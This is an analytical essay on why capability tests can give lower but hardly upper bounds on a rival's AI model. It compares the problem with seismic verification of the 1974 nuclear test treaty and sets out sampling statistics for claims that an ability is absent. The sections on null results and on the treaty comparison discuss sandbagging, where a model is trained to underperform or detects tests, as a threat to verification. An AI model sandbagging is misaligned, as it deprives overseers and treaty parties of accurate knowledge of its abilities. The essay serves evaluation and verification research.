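# What tests can and cannot show about the limits of a rival's AI model

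## What it means to bound what a model can do

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Testers give the model tasks, such as exam questions, programs to repair or computer systems to break into, and record how often it succeeds. Companies run these tests before they release a model, and some governments now run them on models from abroad. In the United States, a government office called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work, and it lists assessing "U.S. and adversary AI systems" among its tasks. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese language model, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading models (CAISI, 2026). Three months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated another Chinese model, released that June, as roughly equal overall to an American model from December 2025.

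Findings like these are based on what the models did when CAISI tested them. A government may also want to establish that a rival's model cannot do some dangerous thing, perhaps because the two states have agreed not to build a model that can. That is much harder, mostly because of what "capability" means.

### Capability relative to a budget

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of fixed numbers called weights. Given any text, the function computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one). Software around the function picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The same weights can do well or badly at a task depending on that software and on how the user words the request.

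Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate the distinction with Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but may still get one wrong in a badly lit room. On the account they attribute to most practitioners, a model can do something if it reliably does it under some set of background conditions. The prompt and the surrounding software are part of those conditions, and only the function with its weights counts as the model. Their own account adds that the success must not be a coincidence, so a model that has memorised the answers to a test has not shown the skill being tested.

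Adding a cost to each set of conditions turns this into a formula:

$$C_B(M,T) = \max_{h \in H_B} \; p(M,T,h)$$

The probability that model $M$ completes task $T$ when someone uses it with method $h$ is $p(M,T,h)$. The model's capability on the task is the largest of these probabilities over $H_B$, the set of all methods that stay within the budget $B$.

The set $H_B$ is very large. It contains every prompt, every scaffold (software that gives the model tools, memory and a chance to check its work), any number of repeated attempts, and any fine-tuning the budget allows. Elicitation is the search through this set for methods that work well. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating many candidate answers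 and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have.

The maximum would be useless without a budget. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model, UNIFORM, that picks every token at random. Given unlimited attempts, it would eventually produce any answer, and given unlimited money for further training, someone could turn almost any model into a different and better one. A budget rules out both cases. It also specifies whose use of the model is being assessed, since a lone criminal and an intelligence service have the resources for different methods. The EU's code of practice for AI companies already requires elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation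 for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

Most published scores do not measure the most a model can do. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that a benchmark score (the result on a fixed set of tasks) is an inference about ability that assumes a theory of what ability is, usually that it equals average performance. They also show that averaging can fail for AI because a model's errors shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding text, so they do not cancel out the way a tired student's slips might. An average over natural phrasings would still be a reasonable target for most purposes, but someone who wants to misuse a model will pick the phrasing that works, so the maximum is what matters for misuse. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out how the testers elicited the capability describes only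 a testing configuration.

### Showing presence and showing absence

Suppose a tester tries one method, $h_1$, and the model succeeds with probability 0.4. Since $C_B$ is the maximum over all methods, this result gives a lower bound, $C_B \geq 0.4$, which holds however many other methods fail. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls such a demonstration conclusive. That is right if the success did not come from luck or memorised answers, though success on a test task may not carry over to the real task it represents.

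A ceiling of 0.4 requires $p(M,T,h) \leq 0.4$ for every $h$ in $H_B$, including prompts nobody has written and scaffolds nobody has invented. A tester who has tried a thousand of these methods knows only the largest value among them, which cannot exceed the largest value in all of $H_B$. So the best result from any testing campaign is a lower bound, even when the campaign was long and the result was poor. The elicitation gap is the distance between that result and what a better-resourced user could get. Barnett and Thiergart object to ceilings on the grounds that no principled method exists for telling how large this gap is.

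Harding and Sharadin's proposed test procedure involves the same jump from some methods to all of them. The evaluator tries several sets of background conditions, but a verdict that the model is unable means it would not reliably succeed under any possible set.

Some papers use "upper bound" to mean the best performance that testers drew out, which hides the problem. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) does this when it contrasts average performance with "upper-bound elicitation". It sensibly advises that, in a small test, people can step in when a model gets stuck on a CAPTCHA or a broken server, since getting stuck there doesn't measure the ability under test. But the best result obtained that way is still a lower bound on what the model can do, though a tighter one.

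A ceiling on what a model can do is still logically possible, but establishing one requires an argument about the methods nobody ran. It is disputed whether any such argument is good enough. Mahran (2026), who is near the sceptical end of the dispute, argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that tests of behaviour alone can never show that a model lacks an ability unless the model cooperates.

### A worked example

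In a hypothetical case, the task is to find and exploit a flaw in a small program. The tester can check automatically whether an attempt worked, and the budget covers tools, up to ten attempts per program and some fine-tuning.

The tester begins with a plain request and gets no successes in 50 trials. As a rule of thumb, zero successes in $n$ independent trials mean the true success rate could be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, or 6% here. That limit applies only to the plain request, so the model could still succeed more often with another method. Even with the plain request, if the true rate were 6%, ten attempts would produce at least one success 46% of the time.

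Next the tester lets the model run code and use a debugger, and it succeeds in 10 of 50 trials, so the best estimate of its success rate is 20%. A model with a true rate of only 10% would succeed at least 10 times in about one such test out of forty, so the tester can defend 10% as a lower bound. The earlier result of zero was due to the test method.

The tester then allows ten attempts on each program and counts it as solved if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of solving a program, known as pass@10, is $1-(1-p)^{10}$. This is 89% if $p$ is 20%, and 65% if $p$ is 10%.

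| Method | Result | Defensible lower bound | Ceiling on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 of 50 | none | unknown |
| Code execution and debugger | 10 of 50 | 10% | unknown |
| Same tools, ten attempts per program | calculated from the row above | 65% | unknown |

The tester has not yet tried fine-tuning, a better scaffold or a better prompt, all of which the budget allows. On this evidence, the true figure could be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

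Something very similar happened with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Barnett and Thiergart report that it at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory flaw) in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. With a new scaffold, Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The weights had not changed, so anyone who took the 5% as the model's limit would have been wrong by a factor of twenty. The 100% applies only to that benchmark and does not show how the model would do against harder flaws.

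### The ladder of access

The share of $H_B$ that a tester can search depends on what access the tester has to the model. Software testers have long distinguished black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapted these terms to AI. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) gives a newer and more detailed version of this classification.

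With query access, the evaluator sends inputs to the model and sees its outputs, usually through an API, an interface to a model that runs on the developer's machines. The evaluator can use prompts, scaffolds and repeated attempts. The results depend heavily on which version is tested, because a developer can switch off the safety filters for the tester or supply a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

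With output-probability access, the evaluator also sees the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. The evaluator can then estimate how likely an answer is without waiting for it to appear in a sample.

An evaluator with fine-tuning access can train the model further on examples of the task. This can remove refusals and bring out abilities that prompting did not.

Weight access lets the evaluator run the model without going through the developer, train it in any way, and read and alter its internal states. Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any process on the model but cannot copy the weights.

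Records of how the model was built, including training data, source code and the developer's own test results, don't fit neatly on this ladder. Casper and colleagues call access to them "outside-the-box". Reading these records doesn't test the model, but it can help testers decide which tests are worth running.

Researchers disagree about which access label covers fine-tuning, a method that matters for setting a ceiling on what a model can do. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues tie it to white-box access or its de facto equivalent. An agreement that promised "grey-box" testing might or might not include fine-tuning, so its drafters would do better to name the methods.

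Testing time also matters. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU code calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In that time testers mostly reuse existing tools, so they search $H_B$ only shallowly, whatever their formal level of access.

### Why a null result can mislead

A null result is one in which the model never showed the ability the testers were looking for. It can mislead for four separate reasons, and the remedy for one usually doesn't help with the others.

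A test can miss an ability if it takes too few samples, because a model that rarely succeeds may not do so before the tester stops. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses runs of 128 attempts, and a model that fails all 128 could still have a true success rate of about 2.3%. Using too few tasks also makes results less certain. CAISI reported a wider margin of error on cyber ability for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, than for other models, because the estimate came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. More testing can fix both problems, if the developer allows it. Charnock and colleagues warn that limits on how fast an evaluator may send queries can make statistically significant results impossible.

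A model can also score too low because testers elicit its abilities poorly, and GPT-4 Turbo's 5% is the standard example. Taking more samples with a poor method only gives a more precise estimate of what that method can elicit. Safety filters also lower scores when testers mistake a refusal for an inability. Testers can address these problems with effort and skill, but nobody knows when the effort has been enough. *The Elicitation Game* notes that in numerous cases people have drawn out hidden abilities from models, sometimes long after release.

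Deliberate concealment, or sandbagging, is a harder case. The developer may have trained the model to do badly on certain tasks, or the model may recognise a test and underperform. Extra samples do not help if the model fails consistently, and better prompts may not help either. Mahran argues that an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one.

Finally, the evaluator may have tested the wrong model, in which case a null result can be accurate for the version tested but not apply to the one that matters. The developer may have a stronger version that it did not offer for testing, or the tested version may change before anyone uses it. Charnock and colleagues raise the second possibility for ordinary commercial releases, where a model can change significantly within a 20-day evaluation.

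### The position of a foreign evaluator

A developer that tests its own model has full access to it. It knows the training data, can fine-tune freely, and can take as long as it likes. It also has a commercial reason to find out how well the model can perform. Past cases show that it can still fail to elicit the model's full abilities, but it is not ordinarily trying to mislead itself.

A foreign evaluator may be testing a model whose developer wants it to score low. Under an agreement that caps capability, a developer close to the cap benefits whenever its model fails a test, and it also chooses which version the evaluator sees, with which filters and for how long. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the model's outputs on those cases while the underlying flaws remain. This weakens an argument for making query access the minimum in any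 audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) holds that evidence from queries can be attributed definitively to the system itself, whereas other evidence is less conclusive. That is true of the system that answered the queries, but queries cannot show whether the rival state will use that same system.

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models that anyone can download, so CAISI needed no permission and could in principle fine-tune them however it wanted. It still lacked the developers' records and could test only what they had chosen to publish.

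The budget also puts the foreign evaluator at a disadvantage. Testers with modest means can plausibly search further through $H_B$ than amateurs who might misuse the model. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this holds against nation-states, which have large resources and classified abilities. If the rival state is the user, $B$ is that state's budget, which the evaluator can only guess at, and the engineers who would spend it may be the ones who built the model.

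## Why a limit on capability needs an upper bound

Two states can agree on many things about AI without either knowing the full capabilities of the other's models. How much a foreign evaluator's weak position matters depends on what the states have promised each other.

### Agreements and the evidence they need

The least demanding promise is to report incidents. If one country's AI system breaks into a foreign network, its government tells the other government, ideally before the break-in is mistaken for an attack. A government could conceal an incident, but the victims may notice. Because the incident itself is the evidence, nobody has to estimate what the model might have done with better tools.

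States can also exchange testing methods. Each side tries the other's method on its own models to see whether the scores go up, which requires only lower bounds. But a developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust its model to them, as Casper and colleagues warned about audits, so a government would probably keep back the methods it meant to use on the other side's models.

Some agreements would take effect only when a model shows a named ability. The parties might promise, for example, to guard a model's weights more closely once it can break into a well-defended network without human help. A single success proves that the duty applies, so a lower bound is again enough. The agreement can still work for models that show the ability, but it offers no assurance about the rest, because a state that tests badly, or doesn't test at all, may never incur the duty.

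In a capability-limit agreement, the parties promise not to build or use models above a stated capability. To check that the other is keeping this promise, each party needs an upper bound on what the other's models can do. For this reason, some proposals avoid measuring capability. The treaty drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), for example, would restrict the scale of training instead.

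### What a test result can settle

Suppose the parties promise to keep $C_B$ at or below a limit $L$ for every model. A test result clearly above $L$ within the budget proves a breach. A best result below $L$ is only a lower bound on $C_B$, so it does not prove compliance on its own.

A poor result can support a ceiling only if the tester knows how a violating model would have scored. Say that any model with a capability above $U$ would score more than $s$ in at least 95% of tests:

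$$\Pr(\text{score} > s \mid C_B > U) \geq 0.95$$

A score of $s$ or less then supports the claim $C_B \leq U$ at 95% confidence. If $U \leq L$, the tester can certify the model. The margin, $U - s$, has to cover both sampling error and the elicitation gap.

Suppose an agreement limits a model to 50% success on an agreed set of hacking tasks, for a user who spends up to $1 million. The tester's best method scores 20%. If the tester can justify a claim that such a user would score at most 20 percentage points higher, the upper bound is 40% and the model complies. If that margin could be 40 points, the upper bound is 60% and the test doesn't show whether the model complies. Because the result depends on the margin, the agreement has to state a budget, a confidence level and a way to calculate the margin, along with the limit itself.

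A finding of breach also needs a margin above the limit, though a smaller one than a finding of compliance needs below it, because a lucky run or memorised answers can push a score over the limit. Results between the two margins prove neither breach nor compliance, so the parties need a rule for who gets the benefit of the doubt. The weapons inspections in Iraq raised the same problem.

### The 150-kiloton limit

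The closest precedent for a measured limit between rivals is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974. Both promised not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons underground (the Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 13). The US Senate had not consented to ratification by 1988, but both governments considered themselves bound. The fullest account of how each side could check the other is *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then did research for Congress.

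American scientists were not at the Soviet test site, so they estimated yields from the seismic waves that each explosion sent through the Earth. They measured the fast compressional waves, which arrive first, and computed a magnitude:

$$m = \log_{10}(A/T) + D$$

$A$ is the size of the ground motion in nanometres, $T$ is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and $D$ corrects for distance. A second formula connects magnitude to the yield $Y$:

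$$m = a + b\,\log_{10} Y + \beta$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ came from explosions of known yield, mostly American tests in Nevada and some French ones in the Sahara. The term $\beta$ corrects for how well the rock under a test site carries the waves. An error of $\delta$ in $\beta$ multiplies every yield estimate for that site by $10^{\delta/b}$.

Even with the right $\beta$, estimates scatter, and seismologists describe the scatter with a factor of uncertainty. A factor of 2 means that the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time. The Office of Technology Assessment compared several methods for an explosion measured at 150 kilotons.

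| Method | Factor of uncertainty | 95% range for a reading of 150 kt |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic methods in routine use for Soviet tests | 2 | 75–300 kt |
| Newer seismic methods that combine several wave types | 1.5 | 100–225 kt |
| Seismic methods at a calibrated site, or a cable buried near the bomb | 1.3 | 115–195 kt |

Even the narrowest range in the table extends 45 kilotons above the limit. On a strict reading, no method could be used to certify that a test measured at exactly 150 kilotons had complied. The test's true yield would have to be well under the limit before anyone could be 95% sure that it had complied.

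### The accusation and the geology

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The dispute that followed was mostly about $\beta$. Nevada is geologically young, and the hot, perhaps partly molten rock beneath it absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly. The same bomb therefore produces a stronger seismic signal in Kazakhstan, and a formula fitted to Nevada overstates Soviet yields unless it is corrected for the difference.

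Surface waves mostly bypass the hot rock, so seismologists could measure the difference by comparing magnitudes from the two wave types at each site. The results for the two sites differed by about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. If $b$ were 1 (the government classified the real value), ignoring an offset of 0.35 would multiply estimated yields by about 2.2, so a lawful 100-kiloton test would appear to be more than 220 kilotons. Panels of seismologists repeatedly advised the government to make a bigger correction, and it did so several times over a decade. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) attributed false claims of Soviet cheating to the failure to account properly for geology.

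The Office of Technology Assessment took much the same view of the accusation. About 10 of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same methods made about as many American tests appear to break the limit. A country that tests at exactly 150 kilotons should expect about half its readings to come out higher. All the Soviet and American estimates fell within the spread that compliance would produce. The office suggested that a single test would need a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons before anyone concluded that a violation was likely.

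Officials had also misused the factor of uncertainty. A Defense Department witness told the Senate that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300. The office called this misleading because it made cheating at double the limit sound easy. With an uncertainty factor of 2, the chance that a 300-kiloton explosion is measured at 150 or less is below 1 in 40. The chance that two such explosions are both measured that low is about 1 in 1,600, and for three it is about 1 in 64,000.

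This calculation assumes that the errors are random. A government planning to cheat can't predict which way a random error will fall, and each extra test makes exposure more likely. But it can exploit a systematic error, such as too large a correction for geology, if it knows about the error and the other side doesn't. Calibrating the test sites was therefore the best way to reduce the opportunities for cheating.

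In July 1987 Soviet negotiators invited American scientists to measure a Soviet test on site and asked to do the same in Nevada. Teams visited each other's sites the following January. The Americans measured yield with a cable lowered into a hole beside the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The resulting Joint Verification Experiment included a Soviet explosion on 14 September 1988. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, put its yield at 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone, very close to the on-site figures. They concluded that the result supported earlier findings of Soviet compliance. Sykes had sat on the advisory panel for the congressional study, so this wasn't an entirely independent check, but the on-site measurements did not depend on his formulas.

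The experiment also shows that a good method can need a wide margin. Sykes and Ekstrom gave an uncertainty factor of 1.28 at 68% confidence. At the 95% level used in the table, that becomes about 1.6 if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The range around 113 kilotons then runs from about 70 to 185, so the seismic estimate alone would not have excluded a breach, and it was the on-site measurement that made the finding of compliance convincing.

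The acceptable level of uncertainty had also changed over the years. In 1974 American officials accepted an uncertainty factor that would be about 2.5 by the later 95% convention. By the late 1980s the administration wanted 1.3, the accuracy it claimed for its cable system. The Office of Technology Assessment objected that governments should decide how much protection they need before considering which instrument they prefer. The same could happen with AI if a government chose its standard of proof to suit its existing tests or, because it disliked the agreement, set one that no test could meet.

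### How far the comparison carries over

A limit on AI capability would have the same basic problem as the treaty. A developer under competitive pressure would build up to the limit, as the negotiators expected weapons designers to do, and test results near the limit would not show whether the developer had exceeded it. The two governments planned for this in 1974 by agreeing that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations but would be grounds for consultation. An AI agreement could adopt a similar rule.

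The comparison fails because an explosion has a single yield, which does not depend on who measures it or change afterwards. A model's capability depends on the user's budget, so the same weights could stay within the limit for a user with $10,000 and exceed it for an intelligence service. Capability can also rise later if someone writes a better scaffold, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo. A model that complied when inspectors tested it could therefore exceed the limit a year later, even if its developer never changed it. The parties would have to decide whether the limit covers only methods known on the day of the test or also methods invented later.

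The errors also differ. Seismic estimates fall on both sides of the true yield, so averaging more stations brings the result closer to it. Apart from luck and memorised answers, the best result of an elicitation campaign falls short of the model's true capability, and averaging doesn't correct that. Repetition also doesn't help in the way it did for the treaty. Three illegal explosions gave seismologists three more or less independent chances to detect cheating, but a model that fails a task because the testers' scaffold is bad will probably fail again with the same scaffold.

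A developer who wants to hide an ability also controls the largest error. In the 1988 report's terms, sandbagging is a systematic error that only one side knows about, which is the kind a cheat can use. A country could also muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which could shrink the low-frequency signal by a factor of about 70. But physical constraints limited how large an explosion could be hidden this way. The Office of Technology Assessment did not consider it feasible to secretly build a cavity large and strong enough to muffle even 10 kilotons, so the method did not threaten a 150-kiloton limit. Nobody has established a comparable upper bound on how much ability a model can hide.

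Imperfect verification can still be useful. The Office of Technology Assessment illustrated this with a frozen river that two countries have agreed not to cross. Thin ice keeps people off if the water is deep and there is little of value on the other bank. Similarly, an imperfect test might enforce an AI limit if the penalty for being caught were severe enough, but only if a developer tempted to cheat is unsure of passing. A weapons designer could not rehearse the seismic reading of an illegal nuclear test, but a developer who knows an evaluator's tests can run them privately until the model reliably scores below the limit. Keeping the tests secret would restore some of the risk of being caught, but it would give up the openness that an exchange of methods requires.

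The report also recommended a phased approach, in which the two sides would start with a limit they could monitor confidently and lower it as they gained experience. States could do something similar with AI by setting the limit far below the level they fear, to leave a margin for testers' errors. They would still need to know how large to make the margin. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71%, so testers who relied on the first result would have needed a margin of 66 percentage points.

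Seismologists did not have a reliable margin at first. They had one by the late 1980s because they had years of data from explosions of known yield, and because the rival government eventually let them calibrate its site. The equivalent for AI would be a collection of models whose full abilities both sides already knew, which each side could use to measure how much the other's testers miss. Such a collection would be difficult to build, because knowing the full ability of even one model requires the kind of upper bound that is in dispute.

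### The United States and China in 2026

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most here, have so far discussed only the less demanding agreements. In 2024 they agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 the delegations planned a protocol on best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models. At a summit in Washington in September, the presidents set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House statement quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) gives the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views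 on risks and benefits, and mentions no limit on what either side may build.

An article in the strategy journal War on the Rocks (2026) classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they include no verification or enforcement. They are like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis, which American leaders used during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The hotline worked without either side knowing the other's full strength, which is encouraging for an AI incident channel. The article describes arms control for AI as less promising, partly because cheating would be hard to detect and states would be reluctant to disclose what their systems can do.

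On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he also said Americans should have no illusions about the differences between the countries, and that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Exchanging methods might help each government find dangerous abilities in its own models, but it would not show that the other's models lack them, particularly if each government holds back its best tests.

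Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The Chinese statement promised more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, and Washington had not yet published its own version when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. Bessent went further in a CNBC interview, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. If the Chinese side confirms it, that would be a real commitment, but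 it concerns how armed forces use AI. Checking it would mean examining command procedures, and capability tests would have little bearing on it.

Meanwhile, the United States is restricting Chinese AI without China's consent. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued new rules on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing opposed them. Export controls don't require a ceiling on anyone's models, which is part of their appeal to a government that doubts it could verify a promise.

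Researchers have begun to prepare for more ambitious agreements. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, which convenes international dialogues on AI safety, published a paper by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. It considers how governments can turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims" and discusses verification through oversight, proof and infrastructure. According to the paper, these mechanisms vary in maturity, and practical arrangements will need more research and testing. A capability limit is a hard case for this approach. The claim "no model of ours exceeds 50% on these tasks for a user with $1 million" is concrete enough, but with today's methods a rival could more easily disprove it than confirm it.

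## The case that enough queries can set a ceiling

Some researchers think that repeated testing can support a claim that a model is unable to do something. They argue that if two governments agree on a prompt, a scaffold and a way of marking the answers, nobody has to search $H_B$, and the only unknown is how often the model succeeds. A tester with only query access can estimate that rate by running the task many times and counting the successes. Doctors and engineers routinely estimate rates from samples, and a sample gives an upper bound as readily as a lower one.

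Few people hold this view without qualification. UK AISI thinks evaluations can support a good argument that a system lacks a dangerous ability, if the system's abilities are low enough and someone explains why the testing was adequate. It is less confident in the argument as scores approach the danger threshold.

### The bound after a clean run

Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who sees a clean run ($n$ failures and no success) can reject any $p$ so large that a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound:

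$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_u = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of thumb $3/n$ works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors call it the "rule of three" and use it to estimate the highest plausible risk of complications they have not yet seen. The warning behind the rule is that observing no events doesn't make the risk zero, which *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, gives trial counts for several limits. At 95% confidence, 29 clean trials put the rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%.

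A rival can try more than once. Putting the upper bound for $p$ into the pass@k formula, $1-(1-p)^k$, gives

$$\text{pass@}k \leq 1-0.05^{k/n}$$

The bound depends only on the ratio of $k$ to $n$. After 100 clean trials, the success rate could still be 2.95% per attempt, which allows a 26% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 95% chance in 100. If a tester makes exactly as many attempts as the rival would, the bound is always 95%, which is close to useless.

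The same formula gives the number of clean trials a tester needs for a chosen ceiling.

| Ceiling on pass@k | Clean trials needed per rival attempt | Clean trials if the rival makes 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | about 4,300 |
| 20% | 13.4 | about 13,400 |
| 5% | 58.4 | about 58,400 |
| 1% | 298 | about 298,000 |

If an attempt costs both sides the same, putting a 5% ceiling on a rival's chance of success costs the tester 58 times what the rival would spend. That is affordable for a question the model answers in seconds, but probably not for a hacking exercise that runs for hours. Even for quick questions, running 58,400 trials in the 20 business days in the EU code means about 2,900 a day, which a developer's limits on query speed could rule out. An agreement with a 50% limit would be much easier and cheaper to check this way than one that required the model to be almost certainly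 incapable.

### Tests that allow for a lucky success

Requiring that the model have no successes at all is a harsh standard. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, treats the claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester picks a threshold rate $p_0$ and assumes that the model's true success rate is at least that high. The tester rejects this assumption only if the observed number of successes would be surprisingly low at that rate.

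With a threshold of 1% and a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold, the exact test gives these figures.

| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

Longer tests don't change the risk of clearing a dangerous model, but they clear more of the harmless ones. The last column shows a problem for an agreement, since a model at half the limit is more likely to fail than pass each of the three tests.

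Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test. After every trial, the tester compares how probable the results so far would be under two rates, say 1% and 0.1%, and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 1.009, and each success divides them by 10. If the tester wants to clear nine in ten models with a true rate of 0.1%, the sequential test can stop after 320 trials if all of them fail, while a fixed test needs 473 trials. They report that the sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is truly absent. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% would fail 298 times in a row slightly more than 5% of the time, so a test that may wrongly clear such a model at most 5% of the time needs at least 299 trials to clear any model.

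Most evaluations cover several abilities, which raises the chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent. The simplest remedy in the paper, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed risk by the number of abilities. With ten abilities, each needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. The correction is unnecessary if an agreement calls for only one verdict, that every listed ability is absent, because the tests would give that verdict falsely only if every ability that is really present went undetected in its own test.

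Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results came from tests too small to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

### A null result that allows a large effect

A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory is a good example of a careful study whose result has a wide range of uncertainty. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. About half could use the internet and the leading models of the time, without safety classifiers, while the others had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

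Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI making novices anywhere from about a quarter as likely to finish to 2.6 times as likely.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Other results pointed towards some benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

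The upper end of that interval is the closest the trial comes to a ceiling, and it is useful because it makes a tenfold improvement very unlikely. But it applies to novices with four hours of training in using AI, 40% of whom never uploaded an image to the model. A state laboratory would use the same models very differently. Hong and colleagues also say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, partly because better tools and newer models could change them.

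### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defends safety tests against critics who think they are nearly worthless. She calculates how much one result should change an evaluator's beliefs. Her "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds between two hypotheses on a given testing budget. It is an upper bound on the strength of the evidence, not on the model's capability.

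Her main example compares a worrying hypothesis, that a model produces harmful outputs at rate $p$, with a reassuring one, that the rate is half as high. The formula works equally well if $p$ is the success rate on a dangerous task. A clean run of $n$ trials multiplies the odds of the worrying hypothesis by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

The table applies this to 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

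| Rate under the worrying hypothesis | Effect of a clean run on the odds | Effect of exactly one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 times towards the lower rate | 6.8 times towards the lower rate |
| 0.2% | 1.7 times towards the lower rate | 1.2 times towards the higher rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times towards the lower rate | 1.5 times towards the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times towards the lower rate | 1.9 times towards the higher rate |

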